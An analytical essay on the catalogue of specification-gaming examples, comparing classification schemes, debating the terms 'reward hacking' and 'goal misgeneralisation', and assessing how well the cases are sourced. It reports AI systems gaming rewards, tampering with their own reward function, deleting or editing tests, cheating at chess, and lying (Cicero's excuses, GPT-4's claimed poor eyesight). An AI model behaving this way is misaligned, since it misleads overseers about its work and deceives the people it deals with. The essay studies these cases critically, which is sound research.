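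Two old entries come close to the empty half. GenProg's repair deleted the trusted output that the tests compared the program's output against, and part of Eurisko earned credit by putting its own name on other parts' work. Both programs changed an input to the rule for awarding points, not the rule itself. Whether this counts as control of the reward channel depends on whether the channel includes those inputs.

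The same puzzle came up in the comments on Alex Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. An AI told to minimise a function's running time had overwritten the timer to return zeros. One commenter thought this looked like hacking the reward itself. Another preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, but accepted that edge cases would exist.

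Turner also describes an experiment that provides examples for the empty category, reward tampering. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000. Turner takes this rarity as evidence that models don't pursue reward for its own sake. The eight trials matter most for classification, because a model that rewrites its reward function is tampering in the full sense. They are still weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted, since the researchers designed the experiment to lead Claude to tamper.

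### Mistakes by the designer

In a 2020 blog post, Krakovna and colleagues sort the cases by cause instead. One cause is badly designed reward shaping, as in their boat example. Another is an incomplete description of the outcome. In the Lego case, they explain, a fuller description would also have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Such conditions are easy to overlook, and leaving one out can make the task much easier to satisfy in the wrong way.

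Human feedback can go wrong too. In one experiment, people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one viewpoint, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

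A fourth cause is a bug in the simulator. A simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a real body couldn't do. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that the agent relied on the designer's false assumption about the simulated physics, probably made without thinking, rather than the bug itself. They imagine a system for directing road traffic whose designers wrongly assume that the routing software has no security holes. The system could exploit those holes even though no simulator is involved.

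Their last cause is reward tampering, for which they give only hypothetical cases. Their traffic system might give people useful directions, or it might nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both satisfy users' preferences, but the second changes those preferences first. They call this tampering, even though no one's computer is involved, because the objective consists of what people want and so is partly stored in their heads.

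A case can have more than one of these causes. The boat's designers used a shaping reward, and they also either left finishing the race out of their description of success or gave it too little weight. The post lists the case under shaping, but it would fit equally well under incomplete description.

### Flawed scores and loose environments

*AI Finds A Way*, the 2026 collection, divides reward hacking, which it treats as another name for specification gaming, into two categories. In one, the score is flawed, and in the other, the score is reasonable but glitches and omissions in the environment let an agent bypass the challenge. Dharna and colleagues say the categories overlap and the boundary between them is "necessarily fuzzy", since scores and environments define a task together.

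In practice, people often decide whether a case counts as gaming by looking at how it was repaired. Samvelyan and colleagues (2019) built a test in which learning agents control small armies in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. In early experiments the rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The agents had instead learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them. The game's own computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over the fighting.

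The case went under loose environments because the researchers changed how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues say that the case would have gone under flawed scores if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for handing over control. The agents' behaviour that led to the change would have been the same either way.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment has the same ambiguity. The researchers added both walls and a penalty to stop hiders from running away forever, and Dharna and colleagues admit that the episode could have gone in either section.

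The line is no clearer in a case that Dharna and colleagues confidently place among the flawed scores. Whidden (2024) trained an agent to play *Pokemon Red* and, to encourage exploration, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent stopped in the first town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on. He could also have removed the animations, which would have changed the environment, or given the agent a description of each scene instead of raw pixels. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent got stuck only because the reward, the animations and the pixel input were combined.

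The table applies all three schemes to six entries. A dagger marks a placement by the scheme's authors, and the other placements are inferences from that scheme's definitions.

| Entry | 2019: gaming or tampering | 2020: cause | 2026: score or environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles a lagoon | Gaming † | Reward shaping † | Flawed score † |
| Arm flips a Lego brick | Gaming | Incomplete description † | Flawed score |
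| Hand hovers in front of the camera | Unclear | Human feedback † | Flawed score † |
| *Q\*bert* agent sets off a bug | Tampering † | Simulator bug | Loose environment |
| Seekers surf on boxes | Tampering, if either | Simulator bug | Loose environment † |
| GenProg deletes the trusted output | Tampering | Tampering | Unclear |

The schemes agree most on the boat and the brick, where a designer plainly picked a bad measure. They disagree on the hovering hand, where the category depends on what counts as the reward, and we can't determine that from the agent's behaviour. If the reward is whatever a person says after watching one camera, the designers chose a poor rule and the agent gamed it. If the reward is supposed to be whether the hand holds the object, and the person only measures this, then the agent interfered with the measurement.

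The two classifications also treat bugs differently. The 2019 split counts both *Q\*bert* and GenProg as tampering. The 2020 causes separate them, because the *Q\*bert* agent stumbled on a faulty game, while GenProg altered the standard by which it was judged. The 2020 version seems better here, because a programmer can fix *Q\*bert* without changing the agent, but a better answer key wouldn't have stopped GenProg.

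### Entries that strain the definition

Several entries fit only part of the definition of specification gaming, or fit all of it without clearly being hacks.

One of them is a language model that Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were training on rewards learned from human ratings when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it. The text was still fluent because the error left in place the pressure towards natural-sounding language.

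This fits the definition, since the model maximised the reward in the code and did the opposite of what anyone wanted. But it's hard to find the hack. If the designers want a high value of $r$ and the program computes $-r$, then

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\,\bigl(-r(\pi)\bigr)=\arg\min_{\pi}\, r(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's way of behaving. The worst behaviour by the designers' standard is simply the right answer to the problem they set. No loophole was involved, and the model didn't need any ingenuity to find one. Krakovna's 2019 split gives an even odder result. The designers had implemented the reward wrongly, so the case counts as tampering, although the model tampered with nothing. That is a sign that the split really classifies the designer's mistakes and not what the agent did.

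The disabled gripper has the opposite problem. In an entry from Ecarlat and colleagues (2015), researchers deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper, and their algorithm found a way of hitting a box that forced the gripper open. This was certainly ingenious, but whether it failed to achieve the intended outcome depends on why the researchers disabled the gripper. If they wanted the box moved, the arm found a way to do it, but if they wanted to learn what an arm can do without a gripper, forcing it open spoiled the experiment.

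The odd running gaits are weaker candidates for gaming. Kidziński and colleagues (2018) describe simulated bodies, with muscles and a skeleton, that learned to get ahead by hopping, making pigeon jumps and diving. If the designers only wanted speed, these are unusual ways to run. They count as gaming if the designers also wanted the running to look human but left that out of the score.

A newer case shows how broadly gaming can be defined. Batra and colleagues (2024) were looking for as many different gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid. They measured how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and they removed the usual rule that ends a run when the body falls too low. They assumed that no walker could reduce its foot contact to about zero, but one did by falling over immediately and pushing itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Dharna and colleagues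 list this among the exploits of loose environments. But the researchers had deliberately loosened the environment to find novel gaits, and they found one, so calling this a successful experiment would make at least as much sense.

The mushroom entry raises a different worry, that the definition may be too broad. Ellefsen and colleagues (2015) evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The two kinds came in alternating order, and the networks learned to alternate their answers without learning anything about mushrooms. The scoring was correct and the mistake was in the order of the data, so the case fits only because the specification includes the training environment. Including it is reasonable, but image classifiers often rely on cues that their designers never meant them to use, such as the background of a photograph. If every one of those cases is specification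 gaming, the list could have thousands of rows.

### Move 37 and other good surprises

Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped brick with AlphaGo's Move 37. The move was a shoulder hit, which presses on an opponent's stone from diagonally above. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the project, recalled that players learn to make such a move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some onlookers thought the operator had misplaced the stone. The poker program Libratus similarly shocked professionals in 2017 by betting about $10,000 on pots of around $100. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, but many have since started making them.

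These choices looked like blunders but were excellent, so strangeness can't be the test. Suppose $R$ is the reward as written and $R'$ is the reward that would capture everything the designer wants. A behaviour is specification gaming when $R$ is high and $R'$ is low. The two rewards are nearly the same in Go, because the rules determine who has won, but they differed greatly in the Lego task.

This also explains why Krakovna and colleagues say that there is no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones. The score can't separate them, because both kinds score well. A designer who could write down $R'$ would have used it as the reward. So the designer has to judge, and often has no view of a behaviour until they see it. OpenAI's researchers, for example, probably had no opinion on whether a seeker may ride on a box before they saw one do it.

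Some cases fall in the middle of the spectrum. Meta's program Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Its designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it, Cicero stopped writing to a player it was about to betray. It drafted honest messages, but a filter rejected all of them as bad strategy. After a move an ally wouldn't like, it often opened the next round by claiming it hadn't seen the ally's message in time.

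Dharna and colleagues put Cicero in their chapter on superhuman performance. Anyone who wanted a winning Diplomacy player would agree, but someone who wanted an honest negotiator would say that Cicero followed the letter of a rule about honesty while evading its purpose, which is almost word for word the definition of specification gaming.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Krakovna keeps a separate list for goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the reward was right. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) that in these cases the system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal doesn't.

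The accompanying paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it has an expert partner that knows the order, and the agent learns to follow the partner closely. The researchers then replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still moves around perfectly well, but it follows the anti-expert and collects negative rewards. In another test, the researchers flip the agent's view upside down and it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is simply a loss of ability.

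We can tell the two failures apart by checking how much reward the behaviour would have earned in training. The boat in the lagoon earned more than it could have by racing. The agent that followed the anti-expert earned negative reward, so its failure can't be blamed on the reward function.

Specification gaming is harder to tell from goal misgeneralisation when people supply the rewards. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which would still explain the best ways to rob a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, since such an answer ought to have received a low reward. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims, so they might have given the robbery advice a high score. That would make it specification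 gaming, and reading the advice isn't enough to tell which it is.

Some researchers use other words for the same distinction. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2025 in *steve2152's Shortform*, his series of short forum posts, that specification gaming roughly corresponds to what he had long called outer misalignment, where the reward doesn't match what we want. Goal misgeneralisation roughly corresponds to inner misalignment, where what the system has learned to value doesn't match the reward. He also reports that Nate Soares, another researcher, dislikes "misgeneralisation" because it suggests that the AI has made a mistake by its own standards. A few people now say "malgeneralisation" instead.

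### The words "gaming" and "hacking"

On Krakovna's blog, a commenter named Stuart made a similar complaint about the word "gaming," saying it implies a system that knows what its designers intend and defies them.

Ordinary usage supports his view. Krakovna and colleagues introduce the idea with the everyday example of a student who copies someone else's homework, and that student knows exactly what the teacher wanted. But their definition doesn't require such knowledge. It describes how a behaviour relates to a rule and an intention, and the intention can be entirely someone else's. Dharna and colleagues say this explicitly about agents that played the dungeon game *NetHack* for points and stayed on the early levels killing monsters, unaware that anyone disapproved.

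With a language model, though, the word may be literally true, and readers can't always tell whether the writer means it literally. This ambiguity revived the dispute in 2025. By then, people commonly used "reward hacking" to mean any sort of cheating by a model.

Byrnes started one of these exchanges that spring by asking why everyone used "reward hacking" for the lying and cheating that users of OpenAI's model o3 had been posting examples of. As he understood the term, it means getting a high reward in training by a strategy that whoever set up the reward didn't want. A customer who asks o3 to fix some code isn't giving it any reward. OpenAI might have accidentally rewarded cheating during training, in which case the reward hacking happened then. Or the training might have been impossible to cheat but still have made the model so ruthless about results that it cheated later. Byrnes thought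 that people who called the behavior reward hacking were assuming the first explanation without evidence.

Zach Stein-Perlman replied that there was some evidence, as Anthropic had said that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code to suit particular test cases because of reward hacking during training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the idea that o3's cheating had a similar origin, but he still thought a customer would be wrong to say that o3 had "reward-hacked" by editing the tests.

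Rauno Arike suggested using both existing terms. Reward hacking would refer to behaviour in training, and specification gaming would cover any behaviour that satisfies an objective literally but misses its point, whether the objective came from a reward or a written request. This definition of specification gaming is close to Krakovna's and would keep METR's case of faked fine-tuning on her list.

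Byrnes tested the proposal with an imaginary customer called Harry, who asks o3 to debug his code and adds "Don't cheat." The model deletes the tests. Harry's request is the specification, and o3 has disobeyed it, so this isn't specification gaming either. Arike agreed that such cases fall outside the definition. Deleting the tests would be gaming if Harry had asked only for code that passes them all, but a failure to follow instructions if he had asked for debugging. Arike wasn't sure how to classify the deletion if Harry had asked o3 to make the tests pass without cheating, because that depends on what "cheating" covers.

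On the other side, a commenter called Kei defended the broad usage. Suppose Kei builds a test environment for a friend, and a model gets a high score in it by doing something Kei didn't want. Kei argued that it would be strange to have to ask whether the friend used the score for training before naming the behaviour. This is a good point about evaluations, which have a score. It doesn't help with ordinary conversations that nobody is scoring, and Kei was more hesitant about those.

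*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a later forum post that credits Byrnes, proposes separate names. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" is what the boat did, where training reinforced an unwanted behaviour because it scored well. "Task gaming" is cheating on a task described to the model in words, for instance by changing an equality check so that it always returns "true". You can see task gaming in a transcript, but diagnosing misspecified-reward exploitation requires knowing the reward function used to train the model.

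Flawed rewards and cheating on tasks often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model may learn to flatter people, or to overuse a word like "genuinely", because a reward model scored it higher than the developers intended, but this doesn't involve cheating on a task. The post also cites work in which models learned to cheat from reading documents about reward hacking, and even from training in which every outcome was labeled correctly. If cheating has causes other than flawed rewards, developers may need to both repair rewards and make models less driven to look successful and more willing to admit failure.

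The post illustrates this confusion with *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, the paper on chess. The paper's introduction explains specification gaming with cases of flawed training rewards, but its experiments show finished models cheating at a task and don't analyze how those models were trained. The post argues that this makes it easy for readers to make an error, though it doesn't accuse anyone of making one.

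METR uses "reward hacking" for all cheating, but it cautions in a footnote that its tests themselves give no reward, so it attributes the cheating on them to what the models learned in training. A commenter quoted the footnote under the post *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, and the post's author replied that this is one plausible cause among several.

The chess experiments led to another argument about how bad an instruction can be before the result stops being the model's fault. One critic imagined hiring landscapers to clear up a pile of branches. It would be worrying if they also knocked down a white gazebo, but if they cleared away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, the fault would lie in the instructions. On this view, anyone can produce specification gaming by being vague. The reply was that nobody had ever applied this standard to the boat, and that calling its behaviour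 gaming never implied malice.

Both are right about their own cases. The boat couldn't understand instructions, so its behavior showed nothing about whether it would follow them. People who read about a language model's cheating draw conclusions about whether to trust it, and because the model can understand instructions, they need to know what it was told. They would also need to hear about Harry's case, which is worse than most of those on the list but doesn't qualify for it because he said exactly what he wanted.

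## How well documented are the cases?

Anyone sorting the cases has to assume that they happened roughly as the list describes, and there are reasons to doubt this. The entries are short (the one on the boat race is 16 words), and many contributors were describing someone else's experiment. Krakovna doesn't repeat the experiments or send the entries out for peer review.

People have hinted at this criticism more often than they have argued for it. One forum reader valued the list because, before it existed, they could never be sure that an example they gave had really happened. Another called such records valuable to the extent that they are accurate. Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, write more bluntly that researchers seldom document specification gaming formally, and that accounts of it circulate mainly as "informal cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes".

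To call a case specification gaming, we have to know what the system did, what it was rewarded for, and what its designers wanted instead. A video can show what the system did and the code can show what was rewarded, but usually only the designers can tell us what they wanted. An entry may document some of these points better than others.

### What the entries cite

*Specification Gaming Examples*, the saved copy of the list, has a column for the original source, so we can check how much of the list is hearsay. The count below classifies each entry by the document named in that column. An entry that gives the title of a research paper counts as a paper, even if its link leads to a blog post about the work. Preprints count as papers, including unreviewed ones.

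| Original source | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper or preprint | 44 | Sims's falling creatures |
| Post by a research laboratory | 5 | The boat race |
| Personal blog, project page or slides | 4 | The Go program that passes forever |
| Video | 3 | Code Bullet's sliding walker |
| Press or magazine article | 3 | Eurisko's fleets |
| Social media, forum or bug report | 3 | The Roomba |

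About seven in ten entries therefore cite a paper, which is better than the criticism suggests. One or two entries could be classified differently. For example, the entry on a simulated robot that tossed its pancake as high as possible cites a project page that could count as a company post, because the software company Unity runs the site.

Even when an entry cites a paper, reviewers may not have checked the incident it describes. Eighteen of the 44 link to a preprint server, although journals and conferences later accepted many of those papers. Reviewers who did read a paper were judging its main result. A reviewer of the Lego paper, for instance, had little reason to ask for evidence of a flip that the paper mentions only in passing.

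At least eight entries came to Krakovna from someone who had worked on the experiment, so the charge that the stories are second-hand is also only partly right. Jan Leike sent four about reward models he had helped build, and Peter Vamplew, David Ha, Nathan Lambert and Jesús Higueras each sent one from their own work. Twenty-eight entries, including some of these, link to a video, animation or picture, which lets readers see the behavior but doesn't prove what the reward was.

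The type of source is a rough guide to how easily a reader can check a case. One of the three entries in the last row of the table cites a bug report by Chopra (2018) about a simulated robot arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead. Chopra posted the report on the simulation software's public page, so a reader could install the same software and check the result. Feldt's aircraft case is documented in a paper, but a reader would need his 1998 simulator to check it.

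The links may not last. Their targets include a Dropbox file and images on Twitter's servers, either of which could disappear without anyone telling Krakovna.

### The weakest entries

The Roomba entry is a quotation from a tweet by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh, and it reached the list through a Tumblr blog. Smingleigh connected a neural network to the vacuum cleaner, with a reward that encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. The entry has no date, but the number in the tweet's address encodes the time of posting, which was on 8 November 2018.

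Nothing about this is implausible. If the reward at each moment was something like

$$r = |v| - c\,b$$

where $v$ is the speed, $b$ is 1 when a front bumper registers a hit, and $c$ is the size of the penalty, then reversing keeps $b$ at 0 whatever the machine runs into. The trick only works if speed counts equally in both directions, which the tweet doesn't mention. Smingleigh may well have done exactly this. But the entry has no video, code or description of the training, so a reader has to take a stranger's word for it.

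The Roomba entry matters more than most because it is one of the few about a machine in ordinary use. In a later forum thread that asked for failures outside toy environments, one contributor took three candidates from the list. One was the Roomba, and the other two were about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In one, the chatbot insisted to a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future, and in the other it threatened a philosophy professor. Both Bing entries must be later additions, because they aren't in the saved copy. The contributor said they couldn't see what either had to do with specification gaming, and it's hard to see what objective a chatbot satisfies by getting the date wrong.

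A comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, is the only source for another entry. Ierymenko (2013) described a genetic algorithm for classifying images that learned to infer the labels from where the images were stored on a hard drive. This could work because a hard drive has to move a part to reach each file, so files in different places take different times to load. If someone had saved all the images of one kind together, a program that could measure loading times could sort them without looking at the pixels. But the one-line summary doesn't explain how the program measured time. Ierymenko was commenting on an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees, so he presumably offered the story as an analogy for people who game a measure, not as scientific evidence.

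The entry on *Elite Dangerous* probably doesn't belong on the list. Citing a 2016 story on the games website Kotaku, Krakovna first writes that the game's AI "started crafting overly powerful weapons". She then quotes a sentence that attributes this to some kind of networking issue, which let computer-controlled ships merge the properties of different weapons. Nothing in the entry suggests that the ships were learning or were rewarded for better weapons, so unless the full story is very different, this was an ordinary software fault.

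Both Eurisko entries rest on one magazine profile by Johnson (1984), although one of them lists Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program, as the author and 1983 as the year. In that entry, Eurisko won a tournament of the war game *Trillion Credit Squadron* two years running. One of its tricks was to spend the budget on a huge number of ships that could neither move nor defend themselves. Other people could confirm the result, since the tournament was public. But it is doubtful whether this was a failure, because Lenat entered his program to win and it won within the rules.

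In the other Eurisko case, part of the program took credit for other parts' work. Nobody outside Lenat's laboratory was in a position to see this happen, and a profile is better evidence of what a programmer told a journalist than of what the program did. The summary also differs slightly from the usual account. It describes a "game-playing agent" that collects points, whereas in the usual account a single rule inside Eurisko raised its own standing among the other rules, and no game was involved.

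The reappearing key in *Montezuma's Revenge* cites a post by OpenAI, so it appears to have a better source than any of these. But it is also the only one of the 62 rows with a warning that the behaviour may be a normal part of the game, and the warning links to a discussion on Hacker News. The anonymous programmers there may be right and OpenAI wrong, since someone who knows an old game well is a better judge of how it works than a researcher using it to test an algorithm.

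Removing all six would leave 56 entries, so the list as a whole doesn't depend on them. But a writer who picks a single striking example is relying on that one entry, and the Roomba is the kind of example people like to pick.

### How the summaries drift

A well-sourced case can still change as people retell it. The reward in the Lego brick case, for example, has been described in three ways. Popov and colleagues say only that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. In the list, the arm was rewarded for getting the brick's bottom face above a certain height. In their blog post, Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for the height of the bottom face "when it is not touching the block", where "it" is presumably the arm.

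These rewards encourage slightly different behaviour. The list's version gives a reward whenever the brick's bottom face is above the threshold height, so lifting the brick and holding it earns as much as flipping it, and flipping is easier. In the blog post's version, lifting and holding earns nothing because the arm is touching the brick, so the arm has to flip the brick or put it down on something. The ban on touching also fits awkwardly with Popov's description, since an arm can't grasp a brick without touching it.

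Every version agrees that the arm flipped the brick because the designers measured the wrong thing, which is enough for most uses of the story. It isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the arm passed up an honest way to earn the same reward.

Accounts of the boat case differ on who made the mistake. In the original, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the reward is the game's own score. The list's row leaves out the reward, and Krakovna and colleagues' post mentions a "shaping reward", which sounds like something the experimenters added.

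Clark and Amodei probably added no rewards of their own to the points in *CoastRunners*. They ran the experiment on Universe, a platform that let an agent use ordinary software by looking at the screen and pressing virtual keys. According to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the platform didn't need access to a program's source code or internals. For Flash games, which ran in a web browser, the team built a neural network that read the score off the screen and passed it to the agent as a reward. If *CoastRunners* worked this way, the game's designers chose the points, and OpenAI mistakenly relied on them as a reward.

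OpenAI credits Catherine Olsson with part of the work on Universe, and Krakovna merged her collection with others. So the details of the experiment became less precise even though the people who compiled these stories were close to it.

Dharna and colleagues wrongly call *CoastRunners* an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test set of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The evidence against this is indirect but fairly strong. Universe offered its Atari games and its Flash games as separate collections, and OpenAI reported applying reinforcement learning to several Flash racing games. On the page with the original account, the text description of the picture uses the phrase "web game interface".

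Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025), from a textbook on value alignment, had called *CoastRunners* an Atari game a year earlier, in the same sentence that correctly mentions Universe. One error may have led to the other, or each may have been a separate assumption, since most researchers of the time tested their agents on Atari games.

The mistake does little harm to the argument, since the researchers did use the in-game score as the reward. But anyone trying to repeat the experiment would look for the game in the wrong place. Even if they found it, they would have trouble running it, because browsers dropped support for Flash at the end of 2020.

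The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures and harms involving AI, labels the boat example "Post-deployment", which implies that the failure happened in use. But OpenAI had only included the game in an internal benchmark. The database's page reproduces the opening of OpenAI's post, so whoever assigned the label could easily have checked the source.

The purpose of an experiment sometimes changes in the list's retelling. The entry "Playing dumb" cites Wilke and colleagues (2001), who worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. In the list's version, a researcher wanted to limit how fast they multiplied, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. He then randomised the test's inputs, and they evolved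 to speed up only some of the time, so some got through.

Dharna and colleagues tell the same story but give the experiment a different aim. In their version, the researchers wanted to study how organisms withstand mutations, and they screened out the faster copiers so that helpful mutations wouldn't interfere. This makes more sense of the experiment, because a programmer who only wanted slower copying could have imposed a limit. But their version leaves out the second round, arguably the better half of the story because it shows that the first fix failed.

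Every retelling includes the organisms that play dead and the boat that goes in circles, but the reward, purpose and setting change between versions. Those details determine whether a case is specification gaming, and of what kind. A summary is usually reliable evidence that something odd happened, but classifying the case requires reading the source.

### The tank that nobody can find

An essay by Gwern Branwen shows what can happen to a story that has no source readers can check. In the usual version, the army trains a neural network that spots tanks in photographs almost perfectly. Then somebody notices that all the pictures with tanks show cloudy days and all the pictures without tanks show sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

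Branwen collected every version of the tank story he could find, the earliest from 1992. They contradict one another on basic points such as what the network had really detected, which in some versions was the time of day, and hardly any name a source. He concluded that the story is probably an urban legend and traced it to a 1960s talk about a network that could find tanks in pictures. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have followed up on his guess, but later retellings presented it as something the researchers had discovered.

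The tank story probably lasted because the kind of failure it describes does happen. A paper documents a similar case, in which networks learned the order in which mushrooms were presented instead of learning to tell them apart. Anyone who knew the field would have found the tank story believable and seen no reason to check it.

Branwen gathered his own examples to give people something better to tell than the tank story, and the links on Krakovna's list still point to a section of his essay labelled "alternative examples". The tank story isn't among the list's 62 entries. The hard-drive classifier, which came from the same section, is included, though it isn't obvious that it belongs there any more than the tank story does. A named person did say that it happened to him, and nobody ever found such a person for the tank story.

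### Asking the people who were there

Two papers have tried to address this problem by going back to the researchers. For the first, published in 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues asked people in evolutionary computation and artificial life for first-hand accounts and checked the facts. The paper has about fifty authors, including Karl Sims, Robert Feldt, Peter Krcah and Westley Weimer, who all ran experiments that the list describes. Entries that cite the paper are therefore closer to the original events than they look. Two entries, about carbon atoms that ended up in one place and a tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents, cite the paper as their original source, and those cases might not have been recorded without it.

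*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, extends the method to the rest of machine learning. Its 26 accounts cover the work of more than 100 researchers. In 16 of them, the researchers tell their own story for the first time. Dharna and colleagues took the other ten from public descriptions such as interviews and papers, and in some cases wrote to the people involved to clear up details. They set direct quotations apart from their own text and list the source of every account.

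The new accounts include details that a summary would probably have left out. Mikayel Samvelyan, whose *StarCraft II* agents ran off the battlefield and let the game's own program fight for them, also described an earlier trick. His team had rewarded agents for damaging enemies, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned not to finish off these enemies, but to let their shields recover and then damage them again.

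*AI Finds A Way* mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or threaten someone. This makes the collection more useful as evidence. When researchers look for bad behaviour and find it, readers have to wonder how hard they pushed the model towards it. Most of the people whose cases appear in the collection were trying to do something else when their system surprised them.

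The one staged case that Dharna and colleagues include shows why it helps to read the full report. In 2023, many people read that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had hired a human worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. It told the worker that it was a person with poor eyesight. Press coverage made this sound like the model's own idea, but the researchers running the test had suggested hiring someone and supplied the account. One of them also clicked the links and typed the text, because the model couldn't browse the web. Dharna and colleagues report that the model chose only the lie about its eyesight, which is still worth knowing but is a much smaller claim than the one people remember.

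The method does not always get even plain facts right. The boat example, with its mistaken Atari label, is one of the accounts the team took from public descriptions. In the chapter on poker, the team quotes Noam Brown comparing competitions in 2015 and 2017, but a note they inserted in the quotation puts the two one year apart. Both errors are small, and readers can catch them only because the sources are available to compare.

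First-hand accounts are also better at establishing what happened than why. Dennis and colleagues (2020) had developed a training method in which one network, the adversary, sets challenges for two learners. It earns the difference between their scores,

$$R_{\text{adversary}} = R_{\text{antagonist}} - R_{\text{protagonist}}$$

so it ought to look for challenges that one learner can already handle and the other can still learn to. When they tried this with a simulated robot, whose joints the adversary could make harder to move, the adversary appeared to push much harder on the protagonist than on the antagonist. The score went up and the training failed.

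Dharna and colleagues present this under a heading about agents that "learned to collude", but they acknowledge that they never fully worked out how the adversary could tell the two learners apart. Perhaps the learners had started to move differently, and the adversary recognised them by their positions. One of the learners, the antagonist, might even have learned to return to positions where the adversary would recognise it, which would be collusion in a fuller sense. The researchers' memories can't settle this, so somebody would have to hide the positions from the adversary and see whether the effect went away.

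A similar case is a language model at OpenAI that turned every story into a wedding party. Paul Christiano's team had trained it too hard against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. A writer called Janus first described it in a blog post, where the only prompts tried came from a collection of fiction. Christiano later suggested that the reward model probably rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other events. His explanation is good, and he was in the best position to give one, but it's still a guess because he hadn't examined the network's workings.

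The designers' intentions are harder to verify. Whether a case counts as specification gaming depends on them, and usually only the designers know what they were. Designers tend to describe what they wanted after they have seen the result, and they may honestly remember a more definite goal than they had at the time. A goal written down before the experiment would help, but few of these projects seem to have left one.

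A collection of anecdotes cannot show how often specification gaming happens, because nobody submits cases in which a system behaved as intended. Neither Lehman's team nor Dharna's set out to repeat the experiments. The closest thing to a replication was accidental. In 2015, Cully and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find new ways for a six-legged robot to walk, and it found that the robot could flip onto its back and move without its feet touching the ground. Nine years later, a different algorithm produced much the same result in Batra's two-legged humanoid, which slid along on its hips.

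## Can the list show how common specification gaming is?

Even if every entry on the list were accurate, nobody could use it to work out how often AI systems game their specifications. The list records about 60 cases of gaming, but calculating a rate also requires the number of systems that people trained over the same four decades without gaming, which nobody recorded.

### The missing denominator

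Suppose that people trained $N$ systems, that a share $p$ of them gamed their specifications, and that a share $q$ of those cases reached the list. For a case to get there, somebody had to notice the behaviour, write about it and pass it on, and Krakovna had to accept it. The expected number of entries $K$ is then

$$K = N\,p\,q \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{K}{N\,q}$$

We know $K$ is about 60, but we don't know $N$ or $q$. The figures in this table are invented, and every row produces 60 entries.

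| Systems trained | Share of gaming cases that reach the list | Gaming cases in all | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 in 10 | 600 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 million | 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 million | All | 60 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60 million | 1 in 10 | 600 | 1 in 100,000 |

Even an exact count of the systems wouldn't show how common specification gaming is. With six million systems, the rate could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, depending on what share of cases people noticed and reported.

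What counts as a system is also unclear. Popov's team trained robot arms under several versions of the reward before one stacked the bricks. Gaming was common in that project if we count every version, but absent if we count only the finished arm.

The share of cases that gets reported also varies by type. A simulated creature falling over makes a good video clip, but duller cases can matter more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions that YouTube once gave too much weight to watch time at the expense of viewers' satisfaction. There is no clip of that to share, though it affected far more people than an upside-down brick did.

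Some exploits presumably never reach any list because nobody notices them. If a system scores well, as OpenAI's boat did, and nobody has a reason to look closer, its exploit counts as a success. So the list can make gaming seem too common, because readers see 60 failures in a row, or too rare, because it leaves out the cases nobody noticed.

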